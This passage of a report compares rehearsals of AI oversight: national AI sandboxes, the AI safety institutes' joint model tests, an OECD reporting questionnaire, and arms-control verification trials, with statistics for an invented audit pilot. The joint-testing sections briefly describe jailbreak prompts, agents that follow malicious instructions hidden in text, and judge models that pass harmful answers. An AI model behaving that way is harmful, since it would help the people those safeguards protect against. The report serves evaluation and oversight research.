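Many of the lessons were about how to select projects. The authorities concluded that a sandbox should check whether suitable test data will be available before it accepts a project. The applicant also needs detailed plans, technical documentation and software that others can test, but must still be able to change the product. A project therefore meets these conditions for only a fairly short part of its development. As one solution, the authorities suggest offering different services at different stages, such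 as a study of legal feasibility for an early idea and a technical check for a product that is almost ready.

They also want sandboxes to accept only legal questions that matter to other firms and that a lawyer couldn't settle. Companies often expect more than the authorities can offer, since the authorities can explain what the law requires but cannot act as the company's legal counsel. The company has to provide competent staff with enough time for the project.

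The authorities made less progress on how to get the lessons back to lawmakers. The EU and the federal government write the rules, but the supervisors who see where the rules cause trouble often work at lower levels of government. The AI Act provides several channels for passing on what they learn, but the authorities could not yet tell how well these work. They could have tested one during the project, for example by sending the Commission a specific question about the overlap with medical device law and recording how long it took to get a usable answer.

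The final report also recommends against strictly uniform procedures, so that volunteers don't have to follow bureaucratic steps that don't suit their case. This is sensible advice for keeping volunteers, but it makes the projects harder to compare. If each one follows a different procedure, a national authority cannot easily estimate how much staff time the next 20 will take. The report gives no staff hours for the two projects it describes.

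The authorities conclude that sandboxes are effective if they choose suitable cases and don't become general advisory services. Two cases with no technical testing, comparison group or pass mark cannot establish this. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that authorities with different responsibilities can work together on one product and produce joint advice.

### Spain's sandbox

Spain ran a larger trial. A royal decree of November 2023 created the country's sandbox while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to Marcelin. The Act regulates high-risk systems more strictly because they could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Examples include AI in medical devices and software that screens job applicants.

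The government received 44 applications. Participants first received training and advice on their legal obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had them checked for compliance with the Act. The sandbox ended on 12 June 2026 with a ceremony where a minister's deputy awarded diplomas for 11 systems that had completed the programme, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

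The ministry did not explain why only 11 of the 12 systems finished. The other may have dropped out for commercial reasons, but if it could not meet the requirements, its case might be more informative than the other 11. METR's pilot with AI companies had a similar weakness, because a company could leave without the public finding out. The ministry's announcement also omits how many problems the compliance check found and how many the firms fixed.

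The most useful result so far is a set of 16 guides that AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, published in December 2025. Two are introductions, one contains self-assessment checklists, and the rest explain individual obligations such as risk management, human oversight and the handling of serious incidents. According to the OECD's *Spanish AI regulatory sandbox pilot guidelines for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), participants, technical advisers, national authorities and a group of experts contributed to the guides. They are not binding, and AESIA will have to update them as European standards and guidance develop.

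Judging by the guides, AESIA seems to have learned enough from the participants to explain the law in practical terms. To test whether other firms can apply the guides without help, AESIA could ask a few firms that were not in the sandbox to prepare their documents using only the guides, then have an independent assessor count the gaps.

On 26 May, about two weeks before the closing ceremony, the Spanish government approved an AI bill that allows further sandboxes, and AESIA plans new calls for applications under it. The approval was not necessarily premature, because EU law requires Spain to have a sandbox anyway. Spain and Germany could use their trials to decide how to run a sandbox but not whether to have one, so both trials were closer to early implementation than to a pilot that could end in rejection.

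### What the regulators practised

The two trials exercised different parts of a regulator's job.

| Part of the job | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Barely; two companies agreed to take part | Yes, from 44 applications |
| Explaining the law to firms | Yes | Yes |
| Working with other authorities | Yes | Yes, at least on the guides |
| Technical testing | No | Not clear from the ministry's account |
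| Checking compliance | No finished product to check | Yes, in the last phase |
| Writing up lessons | Exit reports and a final report | 16 guides |
| Finding what a firm has hidden | No | No reported test |
| Ordering, inspecting or fining an unwilling firm | No | No |

The last two rows matter most for oversight of companies that are reluctant to cooperate. In a sandbox, a firm that dislikes the regulator's questions can usually leave. No high-risk duties had taken effect by the time these trials ended, so the firms had none to break. The first such duties now begin in December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Neither regulator had to prove a violation, defend a decision in court or stop a product that was already earning money.

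A fair defence of sandboxes is that a regulator should learn to understand AI products before it learns to punish their makers, and that a sandbox is good practice for this. But this defence does not justify treating a successful sandbox as evidence that a regulator is ready to enforce the law.

Site selection bias weakens that inference further, since firms that apply for supervision are probably more willing to comply than most. The Czech standards agency has started to ask who would stay away. In a survey described in Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*, it asks organisations whether they would join a first pilot group, might join, or only want the resulting guidance. It also asks which legal questions they find most uncertain. If those who only want the guidance have different questions from those who would join, the pilot group's questions will be a poor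 basis for advising everyone else.

### The British and Singaporean pilots

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has an advantage over the Bundesnetzagentur because it already supervises medical devices. It opened a sandbox for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock, in 2024 and announced five products for the pilot that December. One was software from Philips that drafts summaries of radiology reports. Another, from Lenus Health, predicts which patients with a chronic lung disease are likely to get seriously worse. A third, from Newton's Tree, monitors AI tools that hospitals already use.

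The MHRA used these products to study questions that its existing rules do not answer well. These included what evidence a manufacturer should provide that generated text doesn't contain invented statements, how much a doctor needs to know about the reasons for a prediction, and how a hospital can notice that a tool has become less accurate since approval. Choosing products to fit a regulatory question makes a case more likely to be useful to other manufacturers, which the German authorities also recommended. In 2025 the MHRA reported on the pilot and chose seven more products for a second phase.

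The Airlock doesn't replace the normal approval process, so it mainly tests what the regulator should ask for rather than how well the regulator judges the answers.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 is closer to a trial of outside auditors. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested applications, including the data and instructions around the model, that were in use or close to it.

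The organisers' May 2025 report gave four main pieces of advice. Testers should first work out which risks matter for the application. They should expect to create suitable test data, because it rarely exists already. They should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They can use a language model to grade the answers, but need to check its grades carefully against human judgement.

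Finding usable data was difficult in both Germany and Singapore. The German companies had no data they could lawfully use, and many of the Singaporean testers had no data that matched the application. An audit body should probably budget for making test data instead of assuming that developers will supply it.

The Singaporean pilot showed that firms could find testers and get usable tests done within a few months, but it was not designed to show which testers were good. For that, the organisers would have needed to plant known defects in the applications, or at least assign a second tester to some of them.

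IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into an ongoing Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025 and drafted a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They were building a market for testing more than practising supervision. IMDA didn't need to order anyone to accept a tester, and it had no reason to punish an organisation whose application did badly.

### Evidence from financial technology

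Regulatory sandboxes began in British finance in 2016. Marcelin notes that studies have linked them to less legal uncertainty and more venture investment in financial technology (fintech). *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence, from the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

The British sandbox admitted firms in cohorts, so researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that entered later. This is similar to staggered entry in an audit pilot, except that the regulator chose the firms rather than drawing lots. Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. Participants were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

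The researchers think the sandbox helped partly by reducing regulatory costs and partly by giving investors information about the firm. An investor who can't judge a new payment service may be reassured, perhaps reasonably, that the regulator has looked at it. But the investor's confidence isn't evidence that the regulator looked carefully. If the staff had missed a serious flaw, the firm might have raised just as much money, at least until the flaw came to light.

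To measure the quality of supervision, researchers would need different data, such as how many of the problems that later harmed customers had been noticed by staff during the sandbox. They could also compare complaints about participants' products with complaints about similar products that never went through the sandbox. Without such data, the fintech results give start-ups good reason to apply, but they are only weak evidence that a sandbox improves oversight.

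AI sandboxes may also be harder to run than financial ones. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the AI Act covers a much wider range of risks. It identifies three challenges: giving authorities enough capacity, coordinating them, and making the sandboxes attractive to firms. Attracting firms can conflict with strict supervision.

### Capture and unfair advantage

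A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it supervises at the public's expense. This can happen without bribery, because staff who spend months helping a company improve its product may come to see its success as their own. A sandbox also needs willing participants to look successful. The German authorities recommend publicity and encouraging suitable companies to apply, which is reasonable for a new service, but having to recruit firms gives a regulator a reason to avoid scaring them off.

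The law adds to this pressure. Authorities must use their discretion in a sandbox to support AI innovation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. Marcelin also warns that national authorities may have unequal resources and that firms could choose less strict sandboxes. A country that wants to attract AI companies might then be tempted to relax its supervision.

Capture and unfair advantage are closely connected, because the more valuable a place in a sandbox is, the more a firm gains from influencing who gets one. Participants get advice from the people who will later enforce the law, protection from some fines, and documents that may speed up the assessment of their products. If AI investors react as fintech investors did, participants will also find it easier to raise money.

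Common rules are the main safeguard so far. Transparent criteria, a right of appeal and priority for small firms make it harder to reserve places for well-connected companies. The draft rules are also meant to make sandboxes similar across countries, which would give firms less reason to look for the most lenient country. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared European innovation culture. The recommendation would not be binding, so a country that competed through leniency could ignore it.

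Publishing the lessons reduces the participants' advantage, because their competitors can use the same guidance. Spain's guides do this well, but publishing is harder when the lesson depends on a trade secret. The German authorities asked how a regulator could use what it had learned from one company when advising a rival, and did not find an answer. Companies will stop sharing their secrets if the regulator passes on too much, but passing on too little lets the first company keep an advantage it gained with public help.

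The participant's veto over the full exit report is a problem for the same reason. A firm is more likely to approve a flattering report than a critical one, so the published reports could make both the firms and the regulator look better than they are. The regulator could at least publish how many reports it wrote and how many firms refused publication. Under the draft, the regulator can release non-confidential findings without consent, and it should use that right most when the findings are unfavourable.

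Choosing participants by lottery would make a pilot fairer and easier to evaluate. Spain had 44 applications and admitted 12 systems. If 30 of the applications had met the criteria, the government could have drawn the 12 by lot. Nobody could then have used connections to get a place, and the 18 that lost the draw would have been a fair comparison group. An authority that wants particular kinds of product could hold a separate draw for each kind. A lottery might miss the most instructive case, so the authority may want to keep one or two places outside it and report them separately.

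The draft says that the Commission and the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, should evaluate the sandboxes. It allows the evaluation to be independent but does not require it. An authority is unlikely to report that it has been captured by the companies it regulates, so an outside evaluator seems worth the extra cost.

### Separating the adviser from the inspector

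The strongest safeguard might be to have one team advise a firm and another inspect it. FARI points out that market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, seem well suited to run sandboxes because advising firms fits their job of monitoring compliance. Strictly separating the two teams would waste some knowledge, because inspectors would have to learn about each product from scratch and advisers would never find out which of their advice had failed in practice.

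The hypothetical audit body could measure how much it gains from separating advisers from auditors. Suppose it advises all ten volunteer developers before their audits. It then picks three of the six large developers and two of the four small ones at random, and has the staff who advised them audit them too. For the other five, it uses auditors who have never worked with the developer. Each group of five has 25 deliberately planted defects for the auditors to find.

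Suppose the advisers report 15 of their 25 and the other auditors report 20. If the type of auditor made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would still arise about 11% of the time. As with the pass marks in the test plan, the true uncertainty is greater. The audit body should still treat this result as a reason to keep the teams apart until it has more data, because separation is fairly cheap and capture is hard to reverse.

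Seeded defects would also miss some of the damage, because a friendly adviser may report a missing log but accept a weak argument that a risk is small. An outside expert could re-rate a sample of these judgements without knowing which team had made them.

The pilot should test enforcement in a separate exercise. The organisers could secretly pick one of the ten developers at random and ask it to refuse a request for records. The staff would have to notice the refusal, reject the developer's excuse, issue a formal order and draft a fine. The organisers would record how many days each step took. The withheld records should contain none of the 50 seeded defects, so that the refusal doesn't lower the detection count.

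A developer that has agreed to play this part won't hire a large legal team or lobby a minister. The exercise could still reveal that nobody at the audit body has the authority to sign an order, or that its lawyers need four months to write one. It is better to discover such problems with a volunteer than with a company that is about to release a dangerous model.

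## Rehearsing evaluation and inspection across countries

The German and Spanish sandboxes each worked within one country's institutions. A cross-border rehearsal can test whether teams from different countries reach the same conclusion about a system, whether they can share the underlying data, and whether the party they inspect can protect its confidential information. This matters most when one country wants to rely on another's audits instead of repeating them.

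Similar totals don't prove that two teams agree. Suppose a team from a second country repeats all ten audits in the invented pilot without seeing the first team's results. Each team finds 35 of the 50 seeded defects, so both reach the pass mark and report a detection rate of 70%. Their lists could still look like this:

| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 24 | 11 |
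| First team missed it | 11 | 4 |

The teams agree on only 28 of the 50 defects, or 56%. Two teams that searched independently and each found 70% of the defects would agree on about 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A country that accepted the other's audits would get the same number of findings but learn about different flaws.

### One model and three scores

The AI safety institutes' first joint test produced different scores for the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model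 scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. A law imposing extra duties on models that scored above 92% would have covered this model under the American and British results but not under the Singaporean one.

To find the cause, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. Their software had extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, slightly more than the sum of their margins of error.

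On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. It scored 73.3 with the British team's instructions, 77.5 with the Singaporean team's and 82.7 with those of the American team, which had spent extra time improving them. No single score is the correct one, but an overseer worried about dangerous capabilities should probably pay most attention to the highest, because a determined attacker would also try to improve the instructions. The institutes discussed reporting a range of scores and registering their methods before testing.

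The exercise was a good way to find such problems with few resources, but sharing was easy because anyone could download the model and the benchmarks were public. With a company's unreleased model, an institute might need the company's permission to send its logs abroad. Without the logs, the three teams could not have found out why their scores differed.

### Translation and grading

The network announced a second exercise, on safety tests in different languages, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Institutes and government offices from eight countries and the EU took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent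 and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language checked its judgements.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. The judge model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, the rate was 5% or less. So in some languages, the disagreement rate was as large as the safety gap the exercise was meant to measure. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge tended to accept these answers, while people rejected them.

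An accurate translation can still change what a prompt tests. One prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's work was meant to elicit a copyright violation, but Canadian graders pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been harmless there. English names left in a translated prompt caused another problem by mixing two languages in one test.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them independently, each in one language. The exercise is therefore better evidence about shared translations and grading than about whether nine teams working separately would get the same results. Most languages had only a few graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

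### Agents and faulty test environments

The third exercise covered AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a code interpreter to carry out a task. The network published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

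Grading agents was harder than grading chat answers. In the first part, which covered nine languages, one judge model's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and another's on 23% to 41%. Some differences were about whether the task itself was malicious. In one case, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judge models classified this as harmless.

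Translating the tests also meant translating computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent needed, the tool could fail, which can make an agent look safe. One of the two agents scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on the tests for leaks. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thinks the agents were worse at following malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A regulator that saw only the pass rate could easily mistake the agents' weaker Farsi for better safety.

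In the cyber part, the British, Australian and EU teams varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools had little effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop hardly helped. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one agent's success but made little difference to the other's. The main analysis and the summary of key findings are inconsistent about which agent's success fell.

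Faults in the test environment probably mattered more than some of these settings. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task's instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is solvable before using it to compare models. A national team would benefit from the same advice, but if nobody else was running the test, the team might wrongly blame the model for longer.

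The third exercise seems to be the network's most recent, although the long reports on the last two came out in January 2026. The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego and made Britain its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members and links to a document on best practice. China is not a member, so the exercises cannot show whether rival states would trust each other's tests.

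### A questionnaire for companies in ten countries

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested a simpler form of oversight for the G7. The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its 2023 G7 presidency, had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD drafted a questionnaire to monitor how organisations follow the code, based on their own descriptions. Twenty organisations from ten countries tried the draft between July and September 2024, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024).

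They liked its coverage but found it laborious. Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, 13 asked for more flexible formatting, and 12 wanted clearer instructions. Nine asked for explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Such explanations are particularly important for an international scheme. If a Japanese company counts every security lapse as a significant incident and a Canadian one counts only those that hurt someone, comparing their incident totals does little to show which is safer.

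The questionnaire went into use on 7 February 2025, and the OECD published the first reports, from 19 companies, that April (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Reporting Framework*). Six participants in the pilot had asked for better alignment with other voluntary schemes. The new version had an online platform and matched several other risk management systems, so companies would repeat less work (OECD, *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*). The complaints about length may have taken longer to resolve, since the OECD (2026) released a shorter second version in May 2026, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms take part.

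The pilot's answers were confidential, while answers to the real questionnaire are public. Confidentiality probably encouraged honest criticism of the form, which the pilot was mainly meant to collect. But it also kept the OECD from learning how much companies would leave out once competitors and journalists could read their answers. Four participants had already said they worried about disclosing sensitive information. The OECD could have asked half the participants to write for publication and compared how much detail the two groups gave.

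The pilot did not test whether the answers were true either. For that, it would have needed someone with access to the companies.

### Rehearsing the search for nuclear tests

Arms control has had much longer rehearsals. A ban on nuclear tests is useful only if countries can detect underground explosions, and no country has enough seismic stations on its own territory to monitor the whole world. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, which disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up in 1976, designed a shared monitoring system and tried it out three times. The group drafted a manual for the data centres and instructions for a system-wide exercise before the first trial in 1984.

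In that test, the stations mainly exchanged measurements such as the time and strength of a seismic wave, so an analyst abroad who doubted a measurement could not check it against the recording. For the second test, the group therefore had countries exchange the recordings too. According to the group's 1991 report to the Conference on Disarmament, the recordings considerably improved the lists of seismic events, especially the estimates of depth. Depth helps to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because many earthquakes occur deeper than anyone could dig a test shaft. The AI institutes similarly learned more when they compared transcripts instead of scores.

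The second test's main phase ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. Data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data, then tried to reconcile their results every day. Communications mostly worked well, but much of the rest did not:

- All four centres reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins, and at least three reported about 60%.
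- About 20% of the wave detections arrived after the deadline, and analysts could not match more than half of them to any event.
- Most bulletins came out a day or two later than the planned seven days, and a few were at least fifteen days late.
- About half of the stations were in or around Europe, so the system recorded many small European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America poorly.

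The third test began on 1 January 1995 with one international data centre instead of four. The plan called for about 50 primary stations, supported by 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. According to Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, the organisers had learned from earlier tests that they needed to plan the evaluation before building the system, and they gave the job to experts who knew the system well but did not run it.

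Relying on a single centre avoids conflicting findings, but it also removes a useful check. The new system partly compensated by giving every participating country access to the data, so national experts could still challenge the centre's conclusions. AI institutes could copy this by having one institute run a test and send the full transcripts to the others.

Recruiting countries took much longer than the group had expected, and some needed money or technical help to take part. After a year, 45 countries were contributing data, but coverage was still uneven. In the regions with enough stations, the system detected events about as well as theory predicted, and many of the conclusions were based on those regions alone.

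The group ran the GSETT-3 experiment while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which they finished in 1996. The experiment continued until 20 February 2000, when a permanent data centre in Vienna took over (North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*). Designers also modelled the treaty's other detection networks, such as the one for radioactive particles, on the seismic network. The rehearsal could not resolve the political disagreements, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

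### Inspecting chemical plants and nuclear sites

Unlike seismic monitoring, which can be done from far away, checking a chemical plant usually requires going inside. From the late 1980s, governments carried out trial inspections at their own chemical plants to test procedures for the future Chemical Weapons Convention, and reported the results to the negotiators. A country's own inspectors have little reason to steal its trade secrets, so these trials tested the procedures better than they tested whether confidential information would be protected. Britain also used military sites to practise "challenge" inspections, which another country can demand at short notice.

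A 1984 American draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention called for challenge inspections anywhere and at any time. Practice inspections helped show that such access would expose secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and that inspectors could learn enough without seeing everything. The convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, instead provides for "managed access", which lets the inspected country cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a random selection of buildings to enter. If the country withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. This requirement is stricter than the redaction terms in most AI companies' agreements with evaluators, which let a company withhold evidence without offering a substitute.

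The rehearsals shaped the procedure for challenge inspections, but no country requested one in a real dispute during the convention's first 25 years.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme there after the Gulf War of 1991. After this failure, the agency launched Programme 93+2 in 1993 to find ways to detect undeclared nuclear work, aiming to produce proposals within two years. Volunteer countries hosted field trials of measures such as wider declarations, access to more places, and wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles, which laboratories can analyse for signs of uranium enrichment or plutonium production.

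The method worked well enough for the agency to adopt it, but its success did not give inspectors the right to use every measure everywhere. In 1995 the agency's board separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the basis of the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997 and which applies only to countries that accept it. The protocol also contains a kind of stage gate, since it allows sampling across wide areas only after the board has approved the method and the procedures for using it.

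The trials could not show how a hostile country would behave. A government with a secret weapons programme was unlikely to volunteer.

### How far the analogy holds

All three regimes looked for physical traces. A large underground explosion shakes the ground whether or not a government admits to it, and particles from an enrichment plant can remain on surfaces for years. But a dangerous ability in an AI model may leave no trace until someone asks the right question, and as the maths test showed, a length limit can change how even a harmless ability appears in testing.

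The four seismic centres disagreed about most events even though they had physical traces to study. But they could compare their results with established earthquake catalogues, such as the one kept by the American National Earthquake Information Center. AI evaluators have no independent catalogue of what a new model can do. In audits of records, seeded defects can partly substitute for one, but it is much harder to plant a dangerous ability in a model and be sure that it resembles one that arises by accident.

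Protecting secrets during an inspection is also harder in AI than at a chemical plant, where a company can often cover a control panel without hiding evidence of a weapon. An AI auditor may need to see the training method itself, which is what the company most wants to protect, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

The seismic experts worked for twenty years before the treaty, and their last test ran for five, but the physics of an explosion did not change in that time. AI models change too quickly for a five-year rehearsal of particular tests, so the best parts to copy are the procedures for sharing raw data, resolving disagreements and separating evaluators from operators. AI also leaves some physical traces, such as large data centres and their electricity use, and an agreement about those could borrow more directly from arms control. Several proposals for audits that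 rival states could trust rely partly on such evidence.

The AI institutes have not yet published a joint exercise that tests whether a foreign inspection exposes a company's secrets. The invented audit body could try this with one large and one small developer. Each would let a team from another country repeat its audit, which would take 550 hours in total. Besides the usual five defects, each developer would plant ten invented secrets, such as the name of a fictitious model or a false training cost, near the records the visitors need. Afterwards, the organisers would ask the visitors to write down everything they had learned or guessed about the developer's business. If the visitors found four of the five defects and only one of the ten secrets, the developer would have a much weaker case for keeping foreign auditors out. If they found eight of the secrets, the audit body would need to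 change its procedure before asking a company to risk real ones.

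## Reading the results of a pilot

Suppose the invented audit body has finished its pilot with ten volunteers. Its auditors found 34 of the 50 seeded defects: 24 of the 30 at large developers and 10 of the 20 at small ones. No confidential information leaked. The test plan defined success as finding at least 35 defects, including at least 12 at small developers, and failure as finding fewer than 25. The result falls between the two, so the audit body has to revise its methods and test them again.

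It missed the overall target by one defect, which could easily be bad luck. To decide what to revise, the organisers need to know how much chance could have changed the count, and whether anything about the pilot made the auditors look better or worse than they are.

### How precise is 34 out of 50?

The auditors found 68% of the defects, but with 50 other defects of the same kind they would probably have found a few more or a few fewer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If someone repeated the pilot many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the auditors' long-run detection rate. A standard formula, Wilson's, is:

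[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of defects found, *n* is the number of defects, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| | Defects found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54–79% |
| Large developers | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| Small developers | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |

The pilot can't distinguish auditors who find 60% of defects from auditors who find 75%. At small developers, the true rate could be under a third or over two-thirds. The rate probably does differ between small and large developers, because if auditors were equally good at both, luck would produce a gap at least this large in this direction only about 3% of the time.

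These figures are still too optimistic. The formula treats the 50 defects as independent trials, but the five defects in each audit share a team and a filing system. If the auditors never learn where a developer keeps its monitoring logs, they will miss every defect in those logs.

A common correction divides the number of defects by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of defects per audit and *ρ* is the correlation between results within an audit. If *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, and the 50 defects provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. The overall interval widens to 49–82%, and the one for small developers to 25–75%. Ten audits are too few to estimate *ρ* well, so it makes sense to try several values.

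The audit body should also publish the count for each audit. If the auditors found 3, 3, 2 and 2 defects at the four small developers, their method probably works poorly at small companies. If they found 5, 4, 1 and 0, the total is the same, but the method may be fine and two of the audits may have gone badly wrong. The audit body would then want to find out what happened in those two before rewriting the procedure for everyone.

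### Ten audits without a leak

The pilot's ten audits without a leak are weak evidence that audits protect confidentiality. If each audit has a probability *r* of leaking something, the chance of ten clean audits in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *r* is 26%. By the usual 95% standard, the pilot therefore shows only that the leak rate is unlikely to be above 26%.

To show that the leak rate is below 1%, the audit body would need 299 audits without a leak, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If it audited all 40 developers every year, that would take about seven and a half years. One year of audits without a leak would still be compatible with a leak rate of 7%.

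Moreover, the record only covers leaks that somebody noticed. A competitor that obtained a training method from an auditor's laptop would hardly announce it.

The audit body can learn faster by counting mistakes that are more common than leaks. For example, it could check how often auditors sent a file to the wrong colleague or kept access to a developer's systems after the audit had ended. If either happened in three of the ten audits, the audit body would know what to fix, even though no secret had leaked. It could also plant invented secrets, as in the cross-border exercise, to give itself more to count.

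### Planted defects and real ones

The 68% is a detection rate for planted defects, and real ones may be harder to find. People can only plant defects they can think of, and these tend to be the kinds auditors already know to look for. A planted defect is also usually a clear mistake in one place, such as a missing week in a log. Many real problems are spread over several documents or consist of a bad judgement, such as using a test that is too easy to reveal much about a model's risks.

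A forged record may stand out because it uses the wrong template or its file has a strange date. Staff may have got used to a real problem, or may prefer not to discuss it. If auditors know that every audit contains five planted defects, they have a reason to search until they find five and then stop.

The organisers could avoid some of this by planting anywhere from zero to ten defects in an audit without telling the auditors how many. They could also copy defects from real incidents and ask someone outside the audit body to try to pick out the planted records. If that person succeeds, the detection count is probably too high.

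The second team, which repeats a random 20% of the work, provides a rough estimate of the share of real defects the first team finds. Suppose the second team finds ten real defects in the parts it repeats, and the first team had reported six of them. That suggests a detection rate of 60%, though with only ten defects the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 83%. The estimate is probably too high, because defects that one team finds are likely to be easier for the other to find too.

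The bias can also go the other way. Auditors may notice a planted gap in a log but leave it out of their report because they think it is trivial. The organisers should interview the auditors about the 16 unreported defects before concluding that the auditors never saw them.

### Distortions that more audits won't remove

More audits would narrow the confidence intervals, but they would not remove the differences between the pilot and the institution's normal work. Most of these differences make the auditors look better.

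The choice of staff can affect a pilot's results. Two full-time auditors can do the pilot's 3,000 hours of work in a year, so the audit body can use its two best people. Auditing all 40 developers takes 8,000 hours, and the extra auditors may be less able. The results would be more informative if the audit body drew the pilot's auditors by lot from everyone who will do the job, including new recruits.

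Managers also pay more attention to a pilot. With only ten audits, the director may read every draft report and phone any developer that is late with its records. With 40 audits a year, she would have a quarter as much time for each. To see how much her help matters, she could stay out of five of the pilot's audits, chosen at random.

Cooperative participants make the auditors' work easier too, as they do in a sandbox. A volunteer's staff may explain a confusing file or mention a problem the auditors hadn't asked about. The volunteers also have less reason to cheat than the plants in Gujarat, which the regulator could close.

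Start-up errors have the opposite effect. Auditors using a procedure for the first time will misunderstand some of it and waste hours on the wrong files. If they found 14 of the 25 defects in the first five audits and 20 of the 25 in the last five, they may have learned the job, but those results alone would not establish that their true rate is now 80%.

But suppose the auditors visited the four small developers first and the six large ones afterwards. The same figures could then arise because the auditors are equally good at auditing both sizes and improved with experience, or because they learned nothing and are better at auditing large companies. The audit body cannot separate these explanations afterwards, so it should mix large and small developers from the start.

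### The FDA's precertification pilot

Some pilots end without a usable result. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) piloted a plan to regulate medical software partly by assessing the company that makes it. The FDA normally reviews medical devices one at a time under a law from 1976, which is awkward for software that its makers keep updating. Under the plan, a company would first undergo an "excellence appraisal" of how it develops and maintains software. If it did well, its products would get a shorter review before release, and it would monitor how they performed in use.

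The FDA picked nine companies from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. They included Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, and FDA staff began with a two-day visit to each, according to RAPS's *Companies reflect on first steps in digital health*. The limit was nine because an American agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more parties for the same information.

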